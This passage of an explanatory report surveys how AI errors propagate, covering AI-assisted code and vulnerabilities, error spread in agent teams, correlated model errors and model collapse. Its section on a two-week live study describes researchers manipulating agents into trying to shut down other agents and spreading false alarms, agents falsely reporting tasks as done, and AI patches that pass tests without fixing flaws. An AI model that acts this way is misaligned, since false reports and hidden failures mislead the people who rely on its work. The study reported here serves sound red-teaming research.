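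He and colleagues also found that projects with more warnings and greater complexity added less code in later months. They call this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which fast work leaves problems that slow later work. By their estimates, though, the cycle is too weak to explain why the speed gain vanished. Canceling the gain would have taken roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings.

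A more likely reason is that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. In months when developers were still changing their projects' Cursor settings, they continued to produce more code. Warnings and complexity also rose more in projects with heavier use. Developers who keep using such a tool may therefore continue to work faster but also add more warnings and complexity.

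The typical project in the study was small, with a median of three contributors, and the data end in August 2025. Agents have improved much since then, and companies that require reviews and tests may catch more of the problems. The most informative field evidence from 2026 comes from a very large company and from security databases, and it is mixed.

### Amazon's outages in early 2026

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one that lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, called engineers to a meeting about what had gone wrong.

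A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors, along with new uses of generative AI that did not yet have good safeguards. Fortune (2026) adds that the pattern went back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions of the note.

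Amazon disputed the reports, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that "none of the incidents involved AI-written code". In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had based on an outdated internal wiki.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a change can be "AI-assisted" without AI having written any of the code, but they disagree about how many incidents AI contributed to. The deletion could mean that Amazon wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or that somebody had checked the draft and found it wrong. The published reports don't show which explanation is correct.

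If Amazon's version is correct, the incident is still an example of an old error carrying forward. The original error was in a document instead of a program: somebody failed to update a wiki page. An agent then gave confident advice based on that page, and an engineer acted on it. Without the agent, the engineer might never have found the page, or might have noticed its date.

Amazon responded by adding human checks. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 important systems, according to Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*. Treadwell wrote that the temporary rules would add "controlled friction".

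These rules can reduce both numbers in the volume formula. A senior engineer may catch a defective change, and the wait for approval limits how many changes reach the site. But the time people have for reviews doesn't grow with AI's output. A senior engineer with two hours a day for reviews can spend 12 minutes on each of ten changes, but just over a minute on each if there are 100.

The outages alone don't show whether AI-assisted changes are riskier than others. If AI assists with half of all changes, about half of the outages should involve it even if it has no effect on risk. It would be more useful to compare outages per thousand AI-assisted changes with outages per thousand other changes of similar size and importance. Amazon could calculate these rates from its own records, but the reports don't include them.

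### AI as a finder of faults

AI also removes faults, including many that people left in code years ago. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

Models have done well on real software too. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities repaired in all of 2025.

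The effect on Microsoft was even larger. Microsoft releases most of its security fixes once a month. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counts 570 in July, 400 in August and 974 in September. Kovacs' *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the October release contained 1,413. Microsoft's previous record for a whole year was 1,261, in 2020.

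Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft credits language models for the high number of flaws discovered. At least 78 of the 1,413 flaws patched in October were critical, but attackers were known to be exploiting only one. The patches create work for Microsoft's customers, who often test each update before installing it in case it breaks other software.

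Industry-wide counts usually use CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the numbered entries in a public list of known vulnerabilities. Cisco Talos counted 48,196 in 2025. The security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 by 9 November 2026 (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). By mid-November the total had passed 100,000, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

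Exploitation has not kept pace with the number of vulnerabilities published. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found 495 vulnerabilities with a first sign of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months. The share was 1.9% a year earlier, and Clubic reports that it was still near 1.4% in November. Attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI tools, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities.

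The share of published vulnerabilities that are exploited can fall without a drop in attacks. The Next Web reports that the number of exploited vulnerabilities grew by 10% from one half-year to the next, while the number published grew by 45%. If the share remains at 1.4%, 100,000 CVEs in a year would include about 1,400 exploited vulnerabilities. The 48,196 CVEs from 2025 would include about 900, even at the higher share of 1.9%.

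### Reported flaws and repaired flaws

Finding flaws is useful only if somebody fixes them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which its staff and outside partners use its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software to the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after each project, and records the flaws in a public ledger.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck critically reviewed the ledger. On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since early September, while Anthropic had found almost 12,000 more possible flaws.

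The figure of 217 undercounts the fixes. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 flaws that maintainers had released fixes for, whether or not they had replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck used the narrower status in the ledger. Cornelißen also points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix privately in their own products, and that VulnCheck itself sells vulnerability data.

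Even by Anthropic's count, the backlog is growing. The table compares its November figures with those from May, which Openwall (2026) quotes.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic reported about 150 additional flaws a week over this period, and maintainers repaired about 23 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. However, the share of flaws repaired has doubled, and maintainers have had little time to fix the recently reported ones.

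Some reports are also wrong. Outside security firms have checked only 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings, and Anthropic says that 94.2% of those checked are real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that percentage includes flaws that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic has sent other reports without outside checks, many of them to projects that asked for everything it had found.

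Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program used in a huge number of devices, had a much less favourable result. He received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, while the rest were still undecided. A false report takes up time that a maintainer could have used on a real flaw, so a scanner with many false alarms can slow repairs even as it finds more faults.

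The flaws in the backlog existed before Claude found them, and each of the 629 repairs leaves one fewer, so the backlog doesn't show that software is getting worse. The risk is that attackers can use similar tools to look for the same flaws, and they don't have to wait for a volunteer to write a repair. Microsoft, which employs people to fix its own code, repaired more than twice as many flaws in October as maintainers had repaired from Anthropic's reports since the project began.

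### Repairs written by AI

AI could also write the repairs, which would help with the shortage of people. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by giving ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious and complicated vulnerabilities to repair. They varied the instructions and whether the models could check their work and try again.

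Both models rarely succeeded. A repair counted only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. The models often blocked some ways but not others, or added a check that let the program pass the tests without removing the underlying cause. Some repairs changed the program's behaviour in subtle ways. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause new problems or hide old ones than to fix a flaw properly.

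That conclusion probably doesn't apply to most repairs. The six vulnerabilities were chosen for their difficulty, and studies of operating systems have found that people also get many repairs wrong. No human programmers attempted the same six, so the experiment can't show whether AI is worse. There is still a danger for the maintainers' backlog, because when a repair passes its tests but leaves the cause in place, everybody believes the flaw is gone.

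### Worse software or better detection?

The number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how many exist, how likely someone is to find each one, and how many discoveries enter the public list. A rise in any of these would raise the count.

Most of the rise in 2026 seems to come from better detection. Microsoft made 400 repairs in August and 1,413 in October, and its software can't plausibly have become three and a half times as faulty in two months. Forecasters at FIRST, an international association of security teams, also attributed the year's increase to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Their mid-year figures pointed to about 66,000 CVEs, but the count had far exceeded that by November.

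The slow growth in exploited vulnerabilities fits this explanation but is weaker evidence for it. Attackers have limited time, and many reuse the same few reliable methods. They might exploit about 500 new vulnerabilities every six months whether software was getting better or worse.

None of this rules out that AI-written code is adding vulnerabilities at the same time. A few thousand extra ones would be hard to notice among 100,000. Several kinds of data could separate the two explanations:

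- The age of the faulty code. A flaw in a line from 2015 can't be the fault of an AI coding tool, so a record of when each faulty line entered the program would show how much of the increase is old.
- The same scanner on old and new releases. If one unchanged scanner finds more flaws per thousand lines in the 2026 version of a program than in the 2022 version, the software has probably got worse. The old version has to be the one first released, without later repairs.
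- AI-written and human-written code from the same project and month. This would measure defects per change directly, if projects recorded which changes AI had made.

Another method is to estimate the total number of flaws in a program from the overlap between two independent searches. If one team finds n₁ flaws and the other finds n₂, with k in common, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂/k. Two teams that find 100 flaws each, 50 of them the same, have probably found most of about 200. If only five are the same, the total is nearer 2,000. The estimate is usually too low, because both teams find the easy flaws first, but repeating it every year would show whether the total was growing. The 1,654 duplicates that Garrity counted in Anthropic's ledger can't be used this way, because they are repeats of Anthropic's own findings.

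The counts should also become more informative with time. Suppose that a program contains 1,000 flaws and a better scanner raises the chance of finding each one from 1% to 5% a week. Discoveries rise from 10 a week to 50. If programmers repair what they find and add no new flaws, discoveries then halve every 14 weeks, as in the Goel–Okumoto model. If programmers and their AI tools instead add 20 new flaws a week, discoveries level off at 20 a week, however good the scanner is.

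## Errors that pass between connected AI agents

Developers can divide a job among several agents, so that one searches for information, another analyses it and a third writes the report. A mistake in the search can then reach the report before anyone outside the team sees it. In controlled tests, teams did much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others, and agreement among models was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looked. Yet about 10,000 agents working together solved a famous mathematical problem in September 2026, and a computer checked the proof.

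### How an error reaches the next agent

*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models the simplest kind of team, a chain in which each agent receives the original instructions plus everything the earlier agents wrote. For example, the first agent might read a company's accounts and record revenue of $4.2 billion instead of $2.4 billion. The second then calculates a profit margin from that figure, and the third recommends buying the shares. The second and third agents may reason perfectly and still be wrong. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that an unchecked error can pass down the whole chain.

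The amplification factor, m, has a simple form here. If n agents read a message that contains an error, and each has a probability a of accepting the error and passing it on, then

m = n × a.

With five readers who each have a 10% chance of accepting an error, m is 0.5 and the error will usually die out. With 30 equally careful readers, m is 3 and the error can spread. Adding members can therefore make a team unstable if everyone reads everything.

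Agents can also weaken or correct the errors they receive. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents responded to errors and used the results to predict how much errors would affect the whole team. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the outcomes, compared with 0.47 for a more direct statistical method. The result suggests that developers could estimate a team's weak points before using it, although all the agents tested used Qwen models.

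One reason a second agent may miss the first one's error is that it trusts the text it receives. It often sees only the first agent's conclusion, not how that agent reached it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another of its cases, agents criticised each other's answers until a minority view disappeared.

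Errors can also spread through shared memory. A wrong note in a shared file lasts longer than a message and can mislead agents that start work weeks later, much as an outdated wiki page misled an agent at Amazon. Copying makes this worse. If three agents copy the note into their own reports, a fourth will find three sources for the claim, all of which go back to one mistake.

Finally, the two agents may run on models that make the same mistakes. The second agent then accepts the error because it would have made it too.

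### Single agents compared with teams

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave every arrangement the same tools and roughly the same total number of tokens.

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
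- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also send each other messages.

The researchers defined error amplification in two ways. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The trace-level factor is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text of each run, with a single agent counted as 1.

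| Arrangement | Average success | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised team | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column follows from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues give a slightly higher range for the task-level factor, about 1.1 to 1.3.

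Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. It is also not a value of m, because these agents never read each other's messages. Their mistakes go straight into the joint answer instead of passing from one agent to another. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the trace-level factor on its own did not significantly predict success.

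The evidence that checking helps is better. Compared with a single agent, factual errors were 22.7% less common on average in teams where a coordinator or other agents checked the work, and 4.6% more common among independent agents. Coordination also caused errors of its own, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. The rate of these coordination errors was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

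Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages do not show. On financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a centralised team, and every kind of team beat the single agent by a wide margin. In a team, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations.

On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 28.2% with a team that had a coordinator and 17.0% with independent agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although a third could have done the whole job in a few steps. The effects were smaller on other tasks. Compared with a single agent, agents that debated each other did 9% better at web research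 and independent agents did 35% worse, while every kind of team did slightly worse at repairing software.

Teams mostly stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. This pattern held up better under stricter statistical tests than any other in the data. Better models will pass that mark on more tasks, so this kind of team would have less to add.

The small token budget probably made teams perform worse than they otherwise would have. Each trial averaged about 4,800 tokens, which a single agent spread over about seven turns (roughly 670 tokens each) and a centralised team over about 28 (roughly 170 each). Some failures on planning tasks may therefore have happened because agents had too few tokens per turn to reason well, rather than because errors spread between them. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old.

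### What goes wrong inside teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 runs from seven systems for building agent teams. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the system. The researchers sorted the problems into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, such as vague roles; misalignment between agents, such as one withholding information another needs; and inadequate checking.

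Many of the teams had a checker that did only superficial checks. For instance, a checker may confirm that a chess program compiles without testing whether it follows the rules of chess. The rest of the team then treats the program as finished, so a weak checker can do more harm than marking the program as untested.

Redesigning the teams brought improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%. How a team is organised therefore matters, but many failures remained, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that the problems need more complex solutions. The teams' failure rates are weak evidence of whether teams do worse than single agents, which failed 53% of the time in Kim and colleagues' tests. The teams also used old models such as GPT-4o.

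*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a later study, also found bad checking when it sorted the failures of a different set of agents into the same types. Wrong approval of faulty output had a prevalence of 9.1%, and missing or incomplete checks 8.2%, compared with 15.7% for pointlessly repeating an earlier step. In a chain of agents, though, a wrong approval may do more harm than a repeated step, because the next agent receives faulty output marked as correct.

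### Why agreement among models proves little

Asking a second model to check the first works best if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, the models chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, with 349 models and usually more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

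Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Comparing this agreement with chance overstates how closely the models' errors are linked, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract independent models too. Either way, someone who relies on a second model to check the first would miss the errors they share.

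If three models each get 100 of 1,000 true-or-false questions wrong, and their errors are independent, all three will be right on about 729 questions and all wrong on about one. A unanimous vote will therefore be wrong about once in 730 times.

Now suppose 40 of the questions mislead every model, perhaps because they involve a popular myth. On the other 960, each model makes 60 errors independently of the others. Each model still gets 100 wrong in total, so testing them one at a time would show no difference. But all three are now right on about 791 questions and all wrong on about 40.

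| Who gives the answer | Chance it is wrong, independent errors | Chance it is wrong, with 40 traps |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% |
| Two models that agree | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Three models that agree | 0.14% | 4.8% |

When the questions include traps that every model gets wrong, agreement between two models halves the risk of a wrong answer, and adding a third model reduces it by almost nothing. Even a hundred models would do little better, because they would all still get the trap questions wrong.

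The correlation between any two models' errors in this example is 0.375, which is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. If ρ is the average correlation, k models are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For nine models that comes to 2.2, and however many similar models join the panel, it can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so unanimous models would probably do better on clearer questions.

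Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often models all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on pairs predicted 2.3%. No vote among those models could have produced a right answer to those 17. The count is small, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, but Chen found a similar excess in programming tasks, which were graded by running the code.

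An obvious remedy is to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open-weight models. For two models with the same error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

In one version of the test, which used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly. The formula suggests that lowering each model's error rate would help more. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, the same drop in ρ cuts joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and keeping ρ at 0.36 cuts them to 2.0%.

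### Six agents in a live setting

Benchmarks leave out much of what agents meet in ordinary use, including people who want to mislead them. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord, and ran them for two weeks. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to break them.

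Mistakes persisted in the agents' memory. Their software, OpenClaw, added files of instructions and notes to the model's input at every turn. The agents could edit those files, so a bad edit could influence everything an agent did afterwards.

The study's website describes several cases in which problems spread or could have. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" in an online document, then added harmful instructions to it. Ash tried to shut down other agents and sent them the document. In another case, someone posing as Ash's owner invented an emergency, and Ash sent the false alarm to its whole contact list. After a researcher set up Ash and a second agent, Flux, to relay messages, the two replied to each other for about an hour.

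In several other cases, which involved no attack on the connections between agents, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. Another agent that relied on the report would have based its own work on a false claim.

The same connections also carried useful information. An agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to another agent, Mira. Doug warned Mira, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy without anyone asking them to. Doug also taught Mira to download research papers, adjusting its instructions to suit Mira's different set-up. When a researcher impersonated their owner, the two agents rejected the impostor, but their method of verifying the owner's identity was circular, so they were lucky and might be fooled next time.

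The website lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. These counts aren't failure rates, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one success to prove that a weakness existed. People also started most of the agents' actions. With at most four agents on a server, no chain of errors could run long enough to show whether m was above 1. Behaviour can spread through much larger groups, though. METR reported in August 2026 that many agents in an evaluation had joined in one another's unsanctioned behaviour.

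### Ten thousand agents and one proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous questions in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, one agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked it.

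Results on small teams gave reason to expect that a group this size would produce more messages than its agents could handle. Doubling a team's size more than triples its number of turns, according to the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted. If each of 10,000 agents read everything the others wrote, they would have to accept fewer than one error in 10,000 to keep m below 1.

An exact checker makes such a low rate possible. An agent can check another agent's result instead of trusting it, and because the checker is an ordinary program, it doesn't share the language models' blind spots. False steps may still waste time, but they cannot get into the finished proof.

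With a checker, only one attempt also has to succeed. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof, about ten would find one, and the chance that none did would be about one in 22,000. In a vote, those ten would be outnumbered by the 9,990 that failed, but a checker can identify their proofs as correct. Correlated errors still matter because agents that all overlook the same idea will all fail, but they then produce no proof rather than a false one.

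Failed proofs also do no damage. OpenAI could discard any number of them, whereas Ash's false alarm reached its contacts before anyone could correct it. The mathematicians' agents also had far more computing power than the 4,800 tokens in Kim and colleagues' trials. And a long proof, like a financial analysis, can be split into separate parts for different agents.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence that a large team of agents can find a new approach by itself, but it is still good evidence that such a team can carry out a long argument without its errors spoiling it. If the same 10,000 agents were asked which company's shares to buy, they would have no equivalent test, and most of them might misread the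 accounts in the same way.

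## Errors that enter the training data of later models

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could discard any number of failed proofs, but much of what AI writes stays on the web. Developers collect web text to train new models, so a new model can learn false claims or frequently used phrases from an earlier one. In small experiments, models that learned only from earlier models' output got worse. Commercial models have kept improving, probably because developers keep their older human-written data and choose what to add to it. Even so, some particular errors have passed from one model to the next.

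### How a model forgets

Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024), which attributes most of the loss to sampling. If one page in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, a sample of 1,000 pages has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. A model trained on a sample that omits the disease never writes about it, and a later model that learns only from that model's output can't recover the missing information.

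Models also fit their data imperfectly. If a lake contains fish about 10 cm long and fish about 30 cm long, a model that can only represent one peak will treat 20 cm as the most common length, even though the lake has no fish that size. The next model, trained on the first one's output, learns from these imaginary fish as if they were real and adds its own errors. The training procedure can introduce errors even when a model is capable of fitting the data perfectly.

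Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases "early collapse." It is easy to miss because rare cases hardly affect an average score. In "late collapse," a model's output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

### A bell curve refitted 100 times

The simplest example is a bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (a measure of its spread). A computer draws 100 samples from the curve, estimates the mean and variance from them, draws 100 new samples from the estimated curve, and repeats the process. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the curve that makes the samples most probable, measures spread around the samples' own mean. The samples lie closer to that mean than to the true one, so the estimated variance is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average, where n is the number of samples. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable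 Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the same factor for the first estimate. After k generations,

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ.

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation and is about 37% of the original after 100 generations. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance raise the average.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias but doesn't prevent collapse. The expected variance then stays at its original level, but in a typical run the variance still falls to about 36% of that level after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with this unbiased estimate. The mean also drifts, typically by about one original standard deviation over the 100 generations.

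Larger samples slow all this down. With a million samples per generation, the maximum-likelihood estimate would take about 10,000 generations to lose 1% of the expected variance. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. For a model that learns only how often each word occurs, they showed that a word with λ copies in the original text survives k generations with a probability of at least

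1 − e^(−λ/k).

A word that occurred 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 generations. For a word that occurred only once, that minimum is 1%, and the word has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The model scored 115 before this training and 34 after training on the real articles. Models trained on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse than the model trained on real articles, so they had still learned part of the task. But the ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church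 towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly. Their use of beam search to generate text probably also sped up the loss, because beam search looks for the most likely continuation and so leaves out unusual ones.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

In the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that most earlier experiments had thrown away the real data after the first generation. On the web, new AI-written pages join the old ones instead of replacing them.

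They compared the two cases in a linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation learns from data that the previous models produced, with some random noise added. If synthetic data (data that a model generated) replace the earlier data each time, the error after n generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

If each generation's synthetic data join the real data and all earlier synthetic data, the error is

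σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds σ²d/(T − d − 1) × π²/6. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of inputs, and T is the number of data points that each generation adds. The error is the average squared error on real data, leaving out the noise that no model could predict.

The error stays bounded because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch is a tenth of the total, so its noise moves the model a tenth as far as the first batch's and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The table uses σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111. Its last column shows the error if every batch had been real data.

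| Generation | Synthetic data replace earlier data | Synthetic data join earlier data | All data real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.163 | 0.001 |

Adding to the training data instead of replacing it therefore keeps error from growing without limit, but the hundredth model is still worse than the first, despite having 100 times as much data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also argues that too much accumulated synthetic data leaves a model worse than one trained on real data alone.

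Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. Error rose when they replaced the stories with model output, and stayed level or fell when they added the output to the stories. Error rose faster when the generated text was less random, which supports the suspicion about beam search. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that models can preserve what is in their original data, even if a model wrote it. But in models that generated pictures of faces, error kept rising slowly even when the real photographs stayed in the data, and details such as glasses began to disappear.

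### Which case resembles real training

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have greatly exaggerated the danger. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both this paper and the earlier reply. *Position* identifies eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, loss of variety, and the disappearance of rare cases. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

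Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody deletes the internet after training a model, that datasets are growing, and that developers are getting better at filtering them. Under these conditions, they expect no catastrophic rise in error. They also calculate that total collapse, in which a model can produce only one output, would take so long that people could train trillions of models before noticing it begin. Smaller losses can happen much sooner, since a rare word can disappear in one generation. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this and expect models to lose some rare material, which may particularly affect minority groups.

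The most serious challenge to this optimism is Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who found harm even when real data remain in the mix. In a simple case with N data points in total, their linear model has an error of about

σ²d/N + p²c²,

where p is the synthetic share of the data and c² measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below p²c². Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse even if only 1% of the data are synthetic. In their tests with small GPT-2 models, synthetic stories also slowed the gain from additional data.

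However, the floor can be very low. It is 0.0001c² when 1% of the data are synthetic, compared with 0.25c² when half are. If σ² and c² are both 1, the ordinary error falls to the 1% floor only once there are 10,000 data points for every input. "Collapse" here means that extra data eventually stop helping, which is very different from a model that writes about jackrabbits. Dohmatob and colleagues also count as synthetic any data that differ from the real data used for testing, so a forum full of human misinformation creates a floor too.

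Experiments at a larger scale suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that models learned considerably faster from natural text mixed with web pages rephrased by a language model than from natural text alone. Adding textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch often made results worse, even when most of the mixture was natural text. One likely reason is that a rephrased page keeps the facts its human author supplied. But the study covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so it can't show what would happen after several rounds.

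Turgeman and Tirer's model is closer to the web, where new human writing keeps arriving without being labelled as human. In the model, each generation adds a mixture of real and generated samples to a growing pool and treats them all alike. The estimates eventually approach the truth with any fixed share of new real data, and even with a share that declines towards zero slowly enough.

Learning slows once more than half of the new data are model-generated. Below half, halving the squared error of the estimated mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. Turgeman and Tirer's equations imply that it takes about four times as much when 75% of the new data are generated, and 32 times as much at 90%. These results are for bell curves, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator. The results suggest that a web with a lot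 of AI text would increase the amount of data needed to improve models long before it made them worse.

### How much of the web AI writes

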